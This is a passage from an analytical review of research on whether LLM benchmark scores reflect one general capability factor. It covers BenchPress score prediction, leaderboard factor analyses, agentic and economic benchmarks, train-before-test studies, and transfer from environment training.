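Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the most informative benchmarks, choosing five by adding, one at a time, whichever reduced the error most. The five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, a Codeforces rating for competitive programming, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Given a model's scores on these five, BenchPress predicted the model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With five cheaper benchmarks, the median error was 4.55 points.

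These figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. If every model had all five, the known scores would make up 16% of the total, and only about 40% of the real predictions would be within 3.93 points. The paper presents the result as a measure of how much of the current matrix five scores can reconstruct, and recommends choosing the benchmarks again for any other matrix.

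A test on newly released models is closer to how a developer would use the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random. The median prediction error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

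The known scores count as perfect predictions here too, which affects the median error most for models with few published scores. xAI's Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten are known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest error among the eleven real predictions, so its reported error of 0.5 points is the error of the best prediction, not a typical one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have at least 65 scores each, so the known scores affect their medians less. With ten known scores, the median error was 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

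### What the two factors look like

To interpret the factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled every gap in the matrix and then analysed it. All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign. The loadings range from 0.042 to 0.097, compared with 0.087 if every benchmark counted equally, so no single field dominates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on this factor, and models with about a billion parameters score lowest.

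More than three-quarters of the scores in that table are BenchPress's predictions, which tend to make the pattern look neater than it is. In the published scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlate positively with the first factor.

The second factor separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics. Like Burnham's second component, it gives several Claude models high scores, but here some agentic benchmarks fall at the opposite end from Claude. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that the factor could partly reflect how much a model trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. The benchmarks' age may also play a part, since the mathematics end includes two contests from 2026 and at least two of the coding benchmarks at the other end date from 2024.

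### Hiding every benchmark in the same category

In an experiment that bears directly on narrow skills, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took each of 43 benchmarks, hid all the others in its category, and predicted its scores again. To predict a mathematics benchmark, for example, BenchPress had to rely on benchmarks for coding, reading, agentic tasks and other areas. If some models were much better at mathematics than their general level suggests, hiding the other mathematics benchmarks should have made the predictions worse, because only those benchmarks would reveal the advantage.

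Hiding the category caused no detectable loss of accuracy. If hiding it had no effect, chance would produce a change at least as large as the observed one 73% or 83% of the time, depending on the measure of error. This result fits Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks correlate nearly as well across categories as within them. It is also evidence against the idea that developers have given different models large advantages in different fields.

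The categories overlap, though. Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, appears under coding in its "Hard" version and under agentic tasks in versions 1.0 and 2.0. Hiding the coding benchmarks therefore leaves some very similar tests visible.

In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, whatever its category, and the errors clearly grew. So BenchPress does depend on close matches. Nearly every benchmark appears to have one. Of the 132 the researchers could check, 127 correlated at 0.85 or more with at least one other benchmark, and the median correlation with the closest match was 0.97.

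Many of those partners may be accidental. Like Epoch AI, the researchers required only five models in common. With so few, the best of a hundred possible partners would often reach a correlation of 0.96 or more, positive or negative, by luck. In one example from the paper, GDPval, which is based on paid work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of search agents, but only five models, all leading ones, have both scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this doesn't mean one kind of performance predicts the other.

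The category experiment also can't show that skills carry over from one field to another, because the contingent explanation predicts the same result.

### Where the predictions fail

BenchPress's error is about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. Its predictions are worse for models that are weaker, don't reason at length, have few known scores, or have a pattern of results unlike any other model's. Hiding all models from the same developer had a borderline effect, so having similar results matters more than who made the model.

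A benchmark's scores are hard to predict when they vary widely, when few models have been tested on it, or when no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. For a suite of safety tests, the closest match had a correlation of 0.62, the weakest for any benchmark. The closest match for HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, was a long-context task with a correlation of −0.79, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Small samples could explain either correlation, but safety and medicine are also less similar to the mathematics and coding that dominate the matrix.

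The need for similar models is a problem for the reply. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods that predict a full benchmark score from a sample of its questions. All of them worked best when the new model resembled earlier ones. BenchPress likewise predicted the newest third of models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. A model trained in an unusually narrow way would have an unusual pattern of scores, so the method would be least reliable where the charge is most likely to be true.

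Smola's results are much less favourable. Smola used an earlier version of the BenchPress matrix, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and used scores on five benchmarks to predict the other scores of models that the method had not seen. When Smola's preferred rule chose the five benchmarks, the predictions explained about 5% of the variation in the other scores. Five random benchmarks explained 12%, and no way of choosing them was significantly better than random. On MMLU, where every model has every score, the same approach explained 92%.

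Smola blames the gaps in the matrix, since too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. The choice of method probably matters too. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues used 15 known scores per model and explained more of the variation in that earlier matrix with a neural network than with a standard regression method. The measures of success also differ. Smola's measure squares the errors, so a few large misses can ruin the result, whereas they barely change a median. The two papers' findings are compatible if BenchPress's predictions are usually close but sometimes badly wrong.

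### Scores that developers chose to publish

Most of the scores in the matrix come from developers' own publications, but the paper gives two different figures for the share. According to its text, roughly half of the scores come from sources outside the model's own developer, while according to a caption, about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Both could be roughly right if the caption counts anything published by any developer, because companies often list competitors' results beside their own. The dataset's description doesn't give a share, though it records the type of source for each score.

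Companies with a product to sell decided which results to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that developers' scores may be too favourable and that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. They can also only check BenchPress's predictions against published scores, and a developer has a reason to leave out a benchmark on which its model did unexpectedly badly. Those missing scores may be the hardest to predict. The errors on published scores could therefore understate the errors on tests that nobody ran or reported, which are the ones the method is meant to replace.

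The matrix also leaves out whole fields. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list speech and audio, robotics and scientific simulators as untested. A strong common factor among mostly text-based benchmarks doesn't show whether the same factor would predict how well a model controls a robot.

### Why a shared blind spot stays hidden

A set of benchmarks has a shared blind spot when none of them measures something that matters outside tests. Suppose two models have identical scores on all 133 benchmarks, but only one of them notices when a repair to a program brings back an old bug. The other keeps bringing old bugs back without noticing, like the coding model in Sutskever's anecdote. If no benchmark measures this difference, BenchPress has the same information about both models and makes the same predictions for both. Those predictions could all be exactly right even though a programmer would find the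 first model much more useful.

Models with higher benchmark scores may also be better at noticing old bugs, in which case the first factor would be a good guide to that ability. Better prediction cannot show whether this is true, because predictions can only be checked against other benchmark scores. Someone would have to measure the ability separately.

The blind spot could also be part of the first factor. Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions, a limited length and a definite way to score the result. If training made models better at any task of this form, it would raise their scores on all 133 benchmarks. Every benchmark would then load on the first factor with the same sign, as it also would if models had a general ability.

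Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes between generalising from some test items to more of the same kind and using a score to judge a hidden property of the model. BenchPress goes beyond generalising to similar items, since it predicts scores on quite different benchmarks. But a customer who chooses a model for its scores is using them to judge a hidden property. A 134th benchmark that failed to measure the same things as the others would not help that customer, however accurately BenchPress predicted its scores.

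## Whether economic and agentic benchmarks measure something separate

If the general factor reflected only skill at short questions with definite answers, scores on benchmarks that resemble paid work should not correlate with it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *GDPval*, from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Agentic benchmarks, which involve tools and many steps, overlap with economic ones.

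Published results seem to conflict on whether economic and agentic benchmark scores follow academic ones. In one analysis, a single factor covers both kinds of benchmark, while in another, the correlations between them are mostly negative.

### One leaderboard and a plan fixed in advance

*One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford, uses a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. One operator runs every test on the leaderboard with the same software. An earlier version of it supplied the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Zhu's copy contained 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, and 421 had enough scores to keep. The main results come from the 96 of those, covering 89 models, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

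Zhu classed four of the 12 benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. GDPval scores on this leaderboard are Elo ratings, calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' work. In τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench, the model deals with a simulated customer and must follow a company's rules while changing the company's records.

Zhu wrote down four predictions, with numerical thresholds, before analysing anything. According to file records, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes. These records are the only evidence for that timing, because Zhu did not deposit the plan publicly until afterwards. The paper lists its departures from the plan and reports that two of the four predictions failed.

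### The structural test

The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. All correlations among the 12 benchmarks were positive, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation. Parallel analysis, which compares each component with results from random data, kept one factor. The first component's eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, and the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

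With only one factor, that factor accounts for 100% of the benchmarks' shared variation by definition. To get a more informative figure, Zhu extracted three factors anyway, with sizes of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first factor's share is then 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%. This share is sensitive to the choice of data and method, rising to 90% with one configuration per model and to 94% with ranks in place of scores. The second principal component is only 0.91, so the second factor's 2.34 can't all reflect a separate ability and must include part of the general dimension.

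Zhu then removed the effect of release date, much as Kearns had done for model size, and the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. This was just short of the 15-point fall Zhu had predicted, a figure that came from misreading Kearns's results and that Zhu left unchanged after noticing the mistake. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so these data can't establish that the adjustment weakened the first factor at all. The factor's association with release date is much clearer, with date explaining about half of the variation in models' scores on it.

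After the adjustment, parallel analysis again kept one factor, so by the rule in the plan the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. They do group together if three factors are extracted regardless:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (economic) | Command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (economic) | Professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
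| τ³-Banking (economic) | Banking requests | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench (economic) | Customer service with tools | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Hard command-line tasks | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
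| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

(When factors correlate, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed 1.) The first column looks like an agentic factor, but "economic" doesn't quite describe it. Terminal-Bench Hard, listed as economic in the plan but as scientific coding in the paper, has one of the highest loadings. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, also loads more heavily on this factor than two of the four economic benchmarks. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for τ²-Bench of 0.10 to 0.78.

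### The predictive test

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Zhu split the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the method on four and predicted the fifth. One version of the method used only a model's average score on the other benchmarks, while a second used its scores on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time so that the hidden scores couldn't affect them. Both versions used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

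The simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its interval excludes zero, and it is about a sixth of the variation the average left unexplained. The gain was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, but not for τ²-Bench.

This gain isn't evidence of a separate economic ability, because three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by a slightly larger margin. The average leaves out some information about models, but that information isn't specific to paid work.

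The gain also depends on the method. When Zhu tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many small decision trees to make predictions, the three factors did much worse than the average. The linear result is probably the better guide, because tree methods usually need more than 96 rows of data and here fitted worse than ridge regression even when given only the average. But the plan hadn't specified a method, and the gain becomes a loss with tree methods, so it isn't strong evidence.

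In the paper, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in the economic scores, far less than the plain average did. This low figure is probably a result of how the factor scores were calculated, not evidence against a general factor. The formula removes most of what the three correlated factors share, so the "first factor" in this test has lost most of the general dimension.

The 77% matters more to the dispute than the four extra points, but Zhu didn't adjust for date in this test, so release date and model scale alone explained 46%. The predictors also included other economic benchmarks. The average that predicted Terminal-Bench 2.1 included Terminal-Bench Hard, and the one that predicted τ³-Banking included τ²-Bench. Testing whether academic scores alone predict economic ones would require leaving all four economic benchmarks out of the predictors at once, which Zhu acknowledges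 remains to be done.

Individual models can still fall far from the pattern. Three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings, yet Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than a standard deviation above its predicted rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell furthest below theirs.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A second component must explain much more variation to pass parallel analysis than to be useful for prediction. Parallel analysis takes its thresholds from random data, in which no component dominates and plenty of variation remains for the second. In the raw scores, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed nearly two-thirds of that remainder to reach its threshold of 1.57.

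This test could miss even a clear division between two kinds of benchmark. Suppose correlations were 0.8 within the four economic benchmarks and within the other eight, but only 0.6 between the two groups. The second component would then have a size of 1.25, and the rule would discard it. A predictive test has no such threshold, so an improvement of a few hundredths is enough if it is consistent across models.

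The absence of an economic factor is therefore weak evidence that nothing separate exists. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) wrote cheap benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's occupations. Across ten models, these predicted the GDPval scores for an occupation better than generic benchmarks did, which hints at something more specific than general capability. But ten models is a very small sample, and both sets of tests score a model by comparing its whole answer with another model's, so the shared format could explain some of the agreement.

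### Where general scores failed to predict agents

The negative correlations come from *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a study of base models, which have finished pre-training but haven't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. The researchers wanted a cheap way to tell which base models would become good agents. For 12 models, they compared the base version's scores on general benchmarks with the finished version's scores on agent benchmarks, and most of the correlations were negative.

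Six models scored between 86 and 88 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while the base versions of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored above 92. The finished versions of all three models performed about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the agent benchmarks were more consistent with each other, with GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and LongCat-Flash near the top of several. Qin and colleagues suggest that such models may have a general agentic ability.

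Two features of the comparison would weaken the correlations even if general ability mattered a great deal for agents. The two sets of scores come from different versions of each model, and developers do much of their work on tool use in the training between those versions. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores also fell between 80 and 90, which makes it hard to tell models apart, whereas SWE-bench scores ranged from about 20 to over 60.

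The sample is also small. Some of the 12 models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and with ten models an observed correlation of zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.63 either way. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), for example, two measures of agent safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

Agent scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much rankings on agent benchmarks reflect lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was at least 0.94 for a model together with its scaffold, but for the model itself it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Qin and colleagues took agent scores from public reports and tried to keep the scaffold the same within each benchmark, but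 couldn't always do so.

None of this fully explains why so many correlations were negative, because noise and a narrow range of ability pull a correlation toward zero, not below it. The choice of models might explain the rest. A model can become well known for strong general scores or for being a good agent, and a sample that leaves out models weak at both will tend to show a trade-off between the two. There may also have been a real trade-off, if some developers focused on exam-like skills and others on agents.

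*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a later study of base models, suggests that the correlation depends heavily on the choice of general test. It compared ten base models' scores on such tests with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval, in which the model writes single short functions, but 0.83 for RepoBench, in which it completes code using other files from the same project.

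Yu and colleagues got closer still by replaying agents' successful attempts at coding tasks. They found the first step after which the software's tests passed, then measured how much probability each base model gave to the action taken at that step. On tasks from a separate benchmark, the resulting ranking of base models correlated at 0.96 with SWE-bench Verified. So a base model does contain information about how well it will perform once trained as an agent, but HumanEval measures it poorly. However, the tests that worked were those most like the target benchmark, as we would also expect if the relevant skills were fairly specific.

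### PACE

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted agent scores from tests that are cheap to run, using 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The four agent benchmarks were GAIA, which consists of research questions that require web browsing, and three based on repairing or testing software. All the agent scores came from one scaffold, OpenHands.

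PACE predicts agent benchmark scores from 19 ordinary benchmarks that are cheap to run and have almost 60,000 questions in total. For each agent benchmark, it sets aside one of 14 models and measures how closely success on each question tracks the agent scores of the other 13. It then selects 100 questions. Some are those with the strongest relation to the agent scores, and the rest must also contribute a lot to the main patterns in the whole table of answers. A regression on the selected questions predicts the agent score of the model that was set aside, and the procedure repeats for each model.

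The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and ranked 84% of model pairs correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.89 for two of the software benchmarks, 0.79 for GAIA and 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified. Running the 100 questions costs less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation.

The small errors are less impressive than they look because the models had similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, PACE missed by 2.1 points, while a standard regression method that Song and colleagues tested for comparison missed by only 2.8, even though its rank correlation with the true scores was just 0.15. The correlations are more informative, but they are based on only 14 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.67 correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. That correlation fell to 0.39 when Song and colleagues left out a step that resamples the agent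 tasks to allow for noise.

The way PACE chooses its questions matters more for the general factor. It treats a question that better agents tend to get wrong as just as useful as one they tend to get right. PACE could therefore predict agent scores well even if overall scores on the ordinary benchmarks were unrelated to them. Its success shows that answers to ordinary questions contain information about agent performance, but not that a model with higher academic scores will be a better agent.

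Of the 100 questions the method picked to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 63 came from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one of web pages, although SWE-bench Verified involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate leading models most sharply. Some of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, can't process images, so the visual questions may have worked partly by identifying which kind of model was answering. That would be enough to predict scores well even if the tasks shared no skill. It would also make the method less reliable for new kinds of model, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those in their sample.

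### How far the samples explain the conflict

| Study | Models | What it compares | Source of agent scores | Rank correlation (unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations of 89 models | Finished models on both kinds of test | One operator | 0.79 on average, over all pairs of benchmarks |
| Qin and colleagues | Up to 12 | Base versions with finished versions | Public reports | Mostly negative (ordinary correlations) |
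| Yu and colleagues | 10 | Base versions with finished versions | Public reports and their own runs | −0.39 to 0.83 for existing code tests |
| Song and colleagues | 14 | Finished models on both kinds of test | One scaffold | 0.67 to 0.89, between predicted and actual scores |

The strong positive results come from finished models and consistent testing, and the negative ones from base models. *AgentVQA* (2026), a smaller piece of evidence, fits this pattern. It introduces a benchmark of agentic tasks that involve images, with all tests run in-house. Its rankings correlated at 0.67 with a general visual benchmark, at 0.59 with graduate-level science questions and at 0.44 with questions about charts. These correlations are well above zero but below Zhu's average.

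The range of models also matters. Zhu's 96 configurations differ widely in date and strength, which raises every correlation, while Qin and colleagues compared models of roughly one generation. Models with the same MMLU score could therefore differ by 30 points on SWE-bench even if there is a strong general factor across the whole leaderboard. Nobody has yet taken one group of models and changed the version, the tests and the scaffold one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the conflict each explains.

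The contingent explanation also fits Zhu's higher correlations, because developers now train for both academic and agentic tasks. Qin and colleagues offer some evidence that preparation matters. They built a test for base models that turns agents' work into multiple-choice and completion questions. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B in software engineering, although the two are similar in size and design. They attribute the gap to training data suited to agents, but the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

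## Experiments that train models before testing them

Researchers have to control the training themselves to isolate the effect of preparation. Some give many models the same preparation for a benchmark and then compare them. Others train a model on one kind of task and check whether its results on other tasks change, which researchers cannot learn from correlations between finished models.

### Equal preparation

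Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks in two ways. In direct evaluation, they tested each model as it was. In train-before-test, they first fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on the benchmark's own training examples, then tested it on separate questions. They started from the original model for each benchmark, which produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares direct evaluation to an exam for which some students happen to have covered the material in earlier courses.

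The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree on the order of models. It is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 in direct evaluation to 0.76 after equal preparation. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so if we ignore ties, the average number of pairs in opposite orders fell from about 440 to about 220. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

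| Measure | Direct evaluation | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between language understanding and science | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| First component's share of variation, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

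The rankings from direct evaluation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as contradictory, agree about as well as the rankings Epoch AI calls well correlated. Kendall's τ is usually lower than the rank correlation Epoch AI used. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73, and a τ of 0.76 corresponds to about 0.92.

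These results support part of the criticism, because raw scores evidently depend on how much each model trained on similar tasks. The share of variation outside the first component fell from 30% to 14% once every model had the same preparation. So more than half of the apparent differences in the models' particular strengths may have come from differences in preparation.

But the results also count against one form of the contingent explanation, in which the general factor exists because some developers prepare their models for every benchmark and others don't. If that were so, equal preparation should have weakened the factor, but the factor became stronger. Among these models, uneven preparation seems to have obscured the general factor more than it created it.

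Agreement may have risen partly because fine-tuning reduced noise. A model that hasn't learned a benchmark's answer format can score close to chance, so its rank is mostly luck. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created the agreement, though. Before fine-tuning the models, Zhang and colleagues also ranked them by how well they predicted text from 2025, which could not have been in their training data. For base models, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings made after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, as we would expect if instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting raw text.

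The larger problem is that the study doesn't adjust for the computing power used in pre-training, which differs by a factor of about 10,000 across these models. The first component rises with computing power, so the factor that remains after equal preparation could mostly reflect model size and quantity of training data. Zhang considers the factor's nature an open question and mentions data quality and architecture as other possible influences.

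The models are also small and fairly old, and most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, and all of them came out before 2025. When most of them appeared, developers had hardly begun the heavy reinforcement learning on benchmark-like tasks that Sutskever and Karpathy complained about. Repeating the study on the leading commercial models would be difficult because some of their developers don't easily allow customers to fine-tune them.

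### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute training data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on four datasets of 1,000 examples each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

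Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the expected answer format. In the second stage, the model answers each of the benchmark's questions 32 times, and training rewards the most common answer. For example, if 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, training makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not 12 is correct. The method works because the most common answer is usually better than the answer from a typical attempt.

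When models were trained before testing, the rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Training on a benchmark's own questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Wang and Heckel then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In direct evaluation, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training before the test, the lead nearly vanished. The change was even larger for a Llama model on MATH500, where the base version's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version trained for reasoning went from 50.0% to 46.3%. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on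 the output of a much stronger model and kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may reflect familiarity with the task, but the evidence fits a weaker conclusion equally well. Their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and several of the reasoning versions had been through something similar. The reasoning versions' lead may disappear only because the base model has now learned the same thing, quickly and with almost no correct answers to learn from. The direct scores also came from the original papers, which may have used different test settings. Someone who used the Llama base model without preparing it would still get the version that scored 0.6%.

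Lack of preparation can also hide a model's ability on important tasks. On a benchmark of hospital cases, where the model diagnoses a patient from their records, the method raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. The method needed the labelled example here. Without it, another Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority.

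Majority voting doesn't suit code, where many different programs can be correct, and Wang and Heckel haven't extended the method to agents. Developers now buy many of their training environments in these two areas.

### Corecraft

Neither of these studies shows whether training for one task improves performance on another. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tested each fine-tuned model only on the benchmark it had trained for. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a single environment and looked for improvement on other tasks. The team, which includes Heiner, works for the data vendor Surge AI. Surge has built a suite of environments that includes Corecraft, so it benefits if AI developers believe that a well-made environment teaches general skills.

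Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional online shop for computer parts. The model has 23 tools for actions such as searching orders, checking whether parts fit together and processing returns. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a language model graded each response against it. The reward during training was the share of checklist items the response satisfied, but in the evaluation a response passed only if it satisfied all of them.

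Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 tasks held out from training, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, or by about 17 tasks. It also improved on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
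| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 software applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel | Making several correct requests to software at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| BFCL Simple | Making one correct request to software | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

*Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a shorter workshop version, reports only the gains on τ²-Bench Retail and BFCL Parallel. Both benchmarks are fairly similar to Corecraft. τ²-Bench Retail also involves customer service for a shop, and BFCL tests a step that almost any task with tools requires. Improvement on them shows that the model did more than memorize Corecraft's products and tools, but it doesn't show that the model became more capable in general.

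Toolathlon is better evidence because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. After training, the model passed 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. But the tasks still require many steps with software tools, and 11 involve online shops. Mehta and colleagues write that the gains were broadest in categories that resemble Corecraft in structure, but their breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, so it doesn't show which categories improved.

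The trained model's rank among other models also depends on the benchmark. On the held-out Corecraft tasks, it overtook Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.49%. On Toolathlon, it came between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored only 7.21% on Corecraft. Someone who judged the trained model by Corecraft alone would have overrated it, even though some of what it learned carried over.

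Mehta and colleagues think the environment's quality, diversity and realism explain the gains. But they didn't compare it with another environment, so any reinforcement learning with tools might have done the same. As a rough comparison, *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on an older version of BFCL improved Qwen2.5 models by only about one point on a newer version and on τ²-Bench. Corecraft's gains are larger, but that could be because GLM 4.6 is a far larger model.

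### When training on one environment hurts the others

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found the opposite of what Surge reported. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments and tested it in all four. The environments were WebShop (buying products online), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the same starting model.

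| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

The model gained an average of 36 points in the environment it trained in and lost an average of 4 points in each of the others. Liu and colleagues had first trained the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban, so some of the losses may come from forgetting what it learned from those examples. In runs from another starting point without that earlier training, training in any other environment still lowered performance in ALFWorld and WebShop but slightly raised it in Sokoban.

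An environment's realism didn't predict how well training in it preserved the model's other abilities. Sokoban is the least realistic of the four, yet training in it preserved those abilities better than training in ALFWorld. Environments seemed to work better for training if they gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans. To test the effect of more information, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training. Its success in the other environments was then 6% to 43% higher than after ordinary training. They describe their comparison of environments as indicative because it covered only four.

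The two studies may not conflict. The Llama model is less than one-fortieth the size of GLM 4.6, and its four environments are less similar to each other than Corecraft is to τ²-Bench. Skills might transfer mainly between tasks with similar formats, or larger models might transfer them better. Neither study varied both task similarity and model size, so the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

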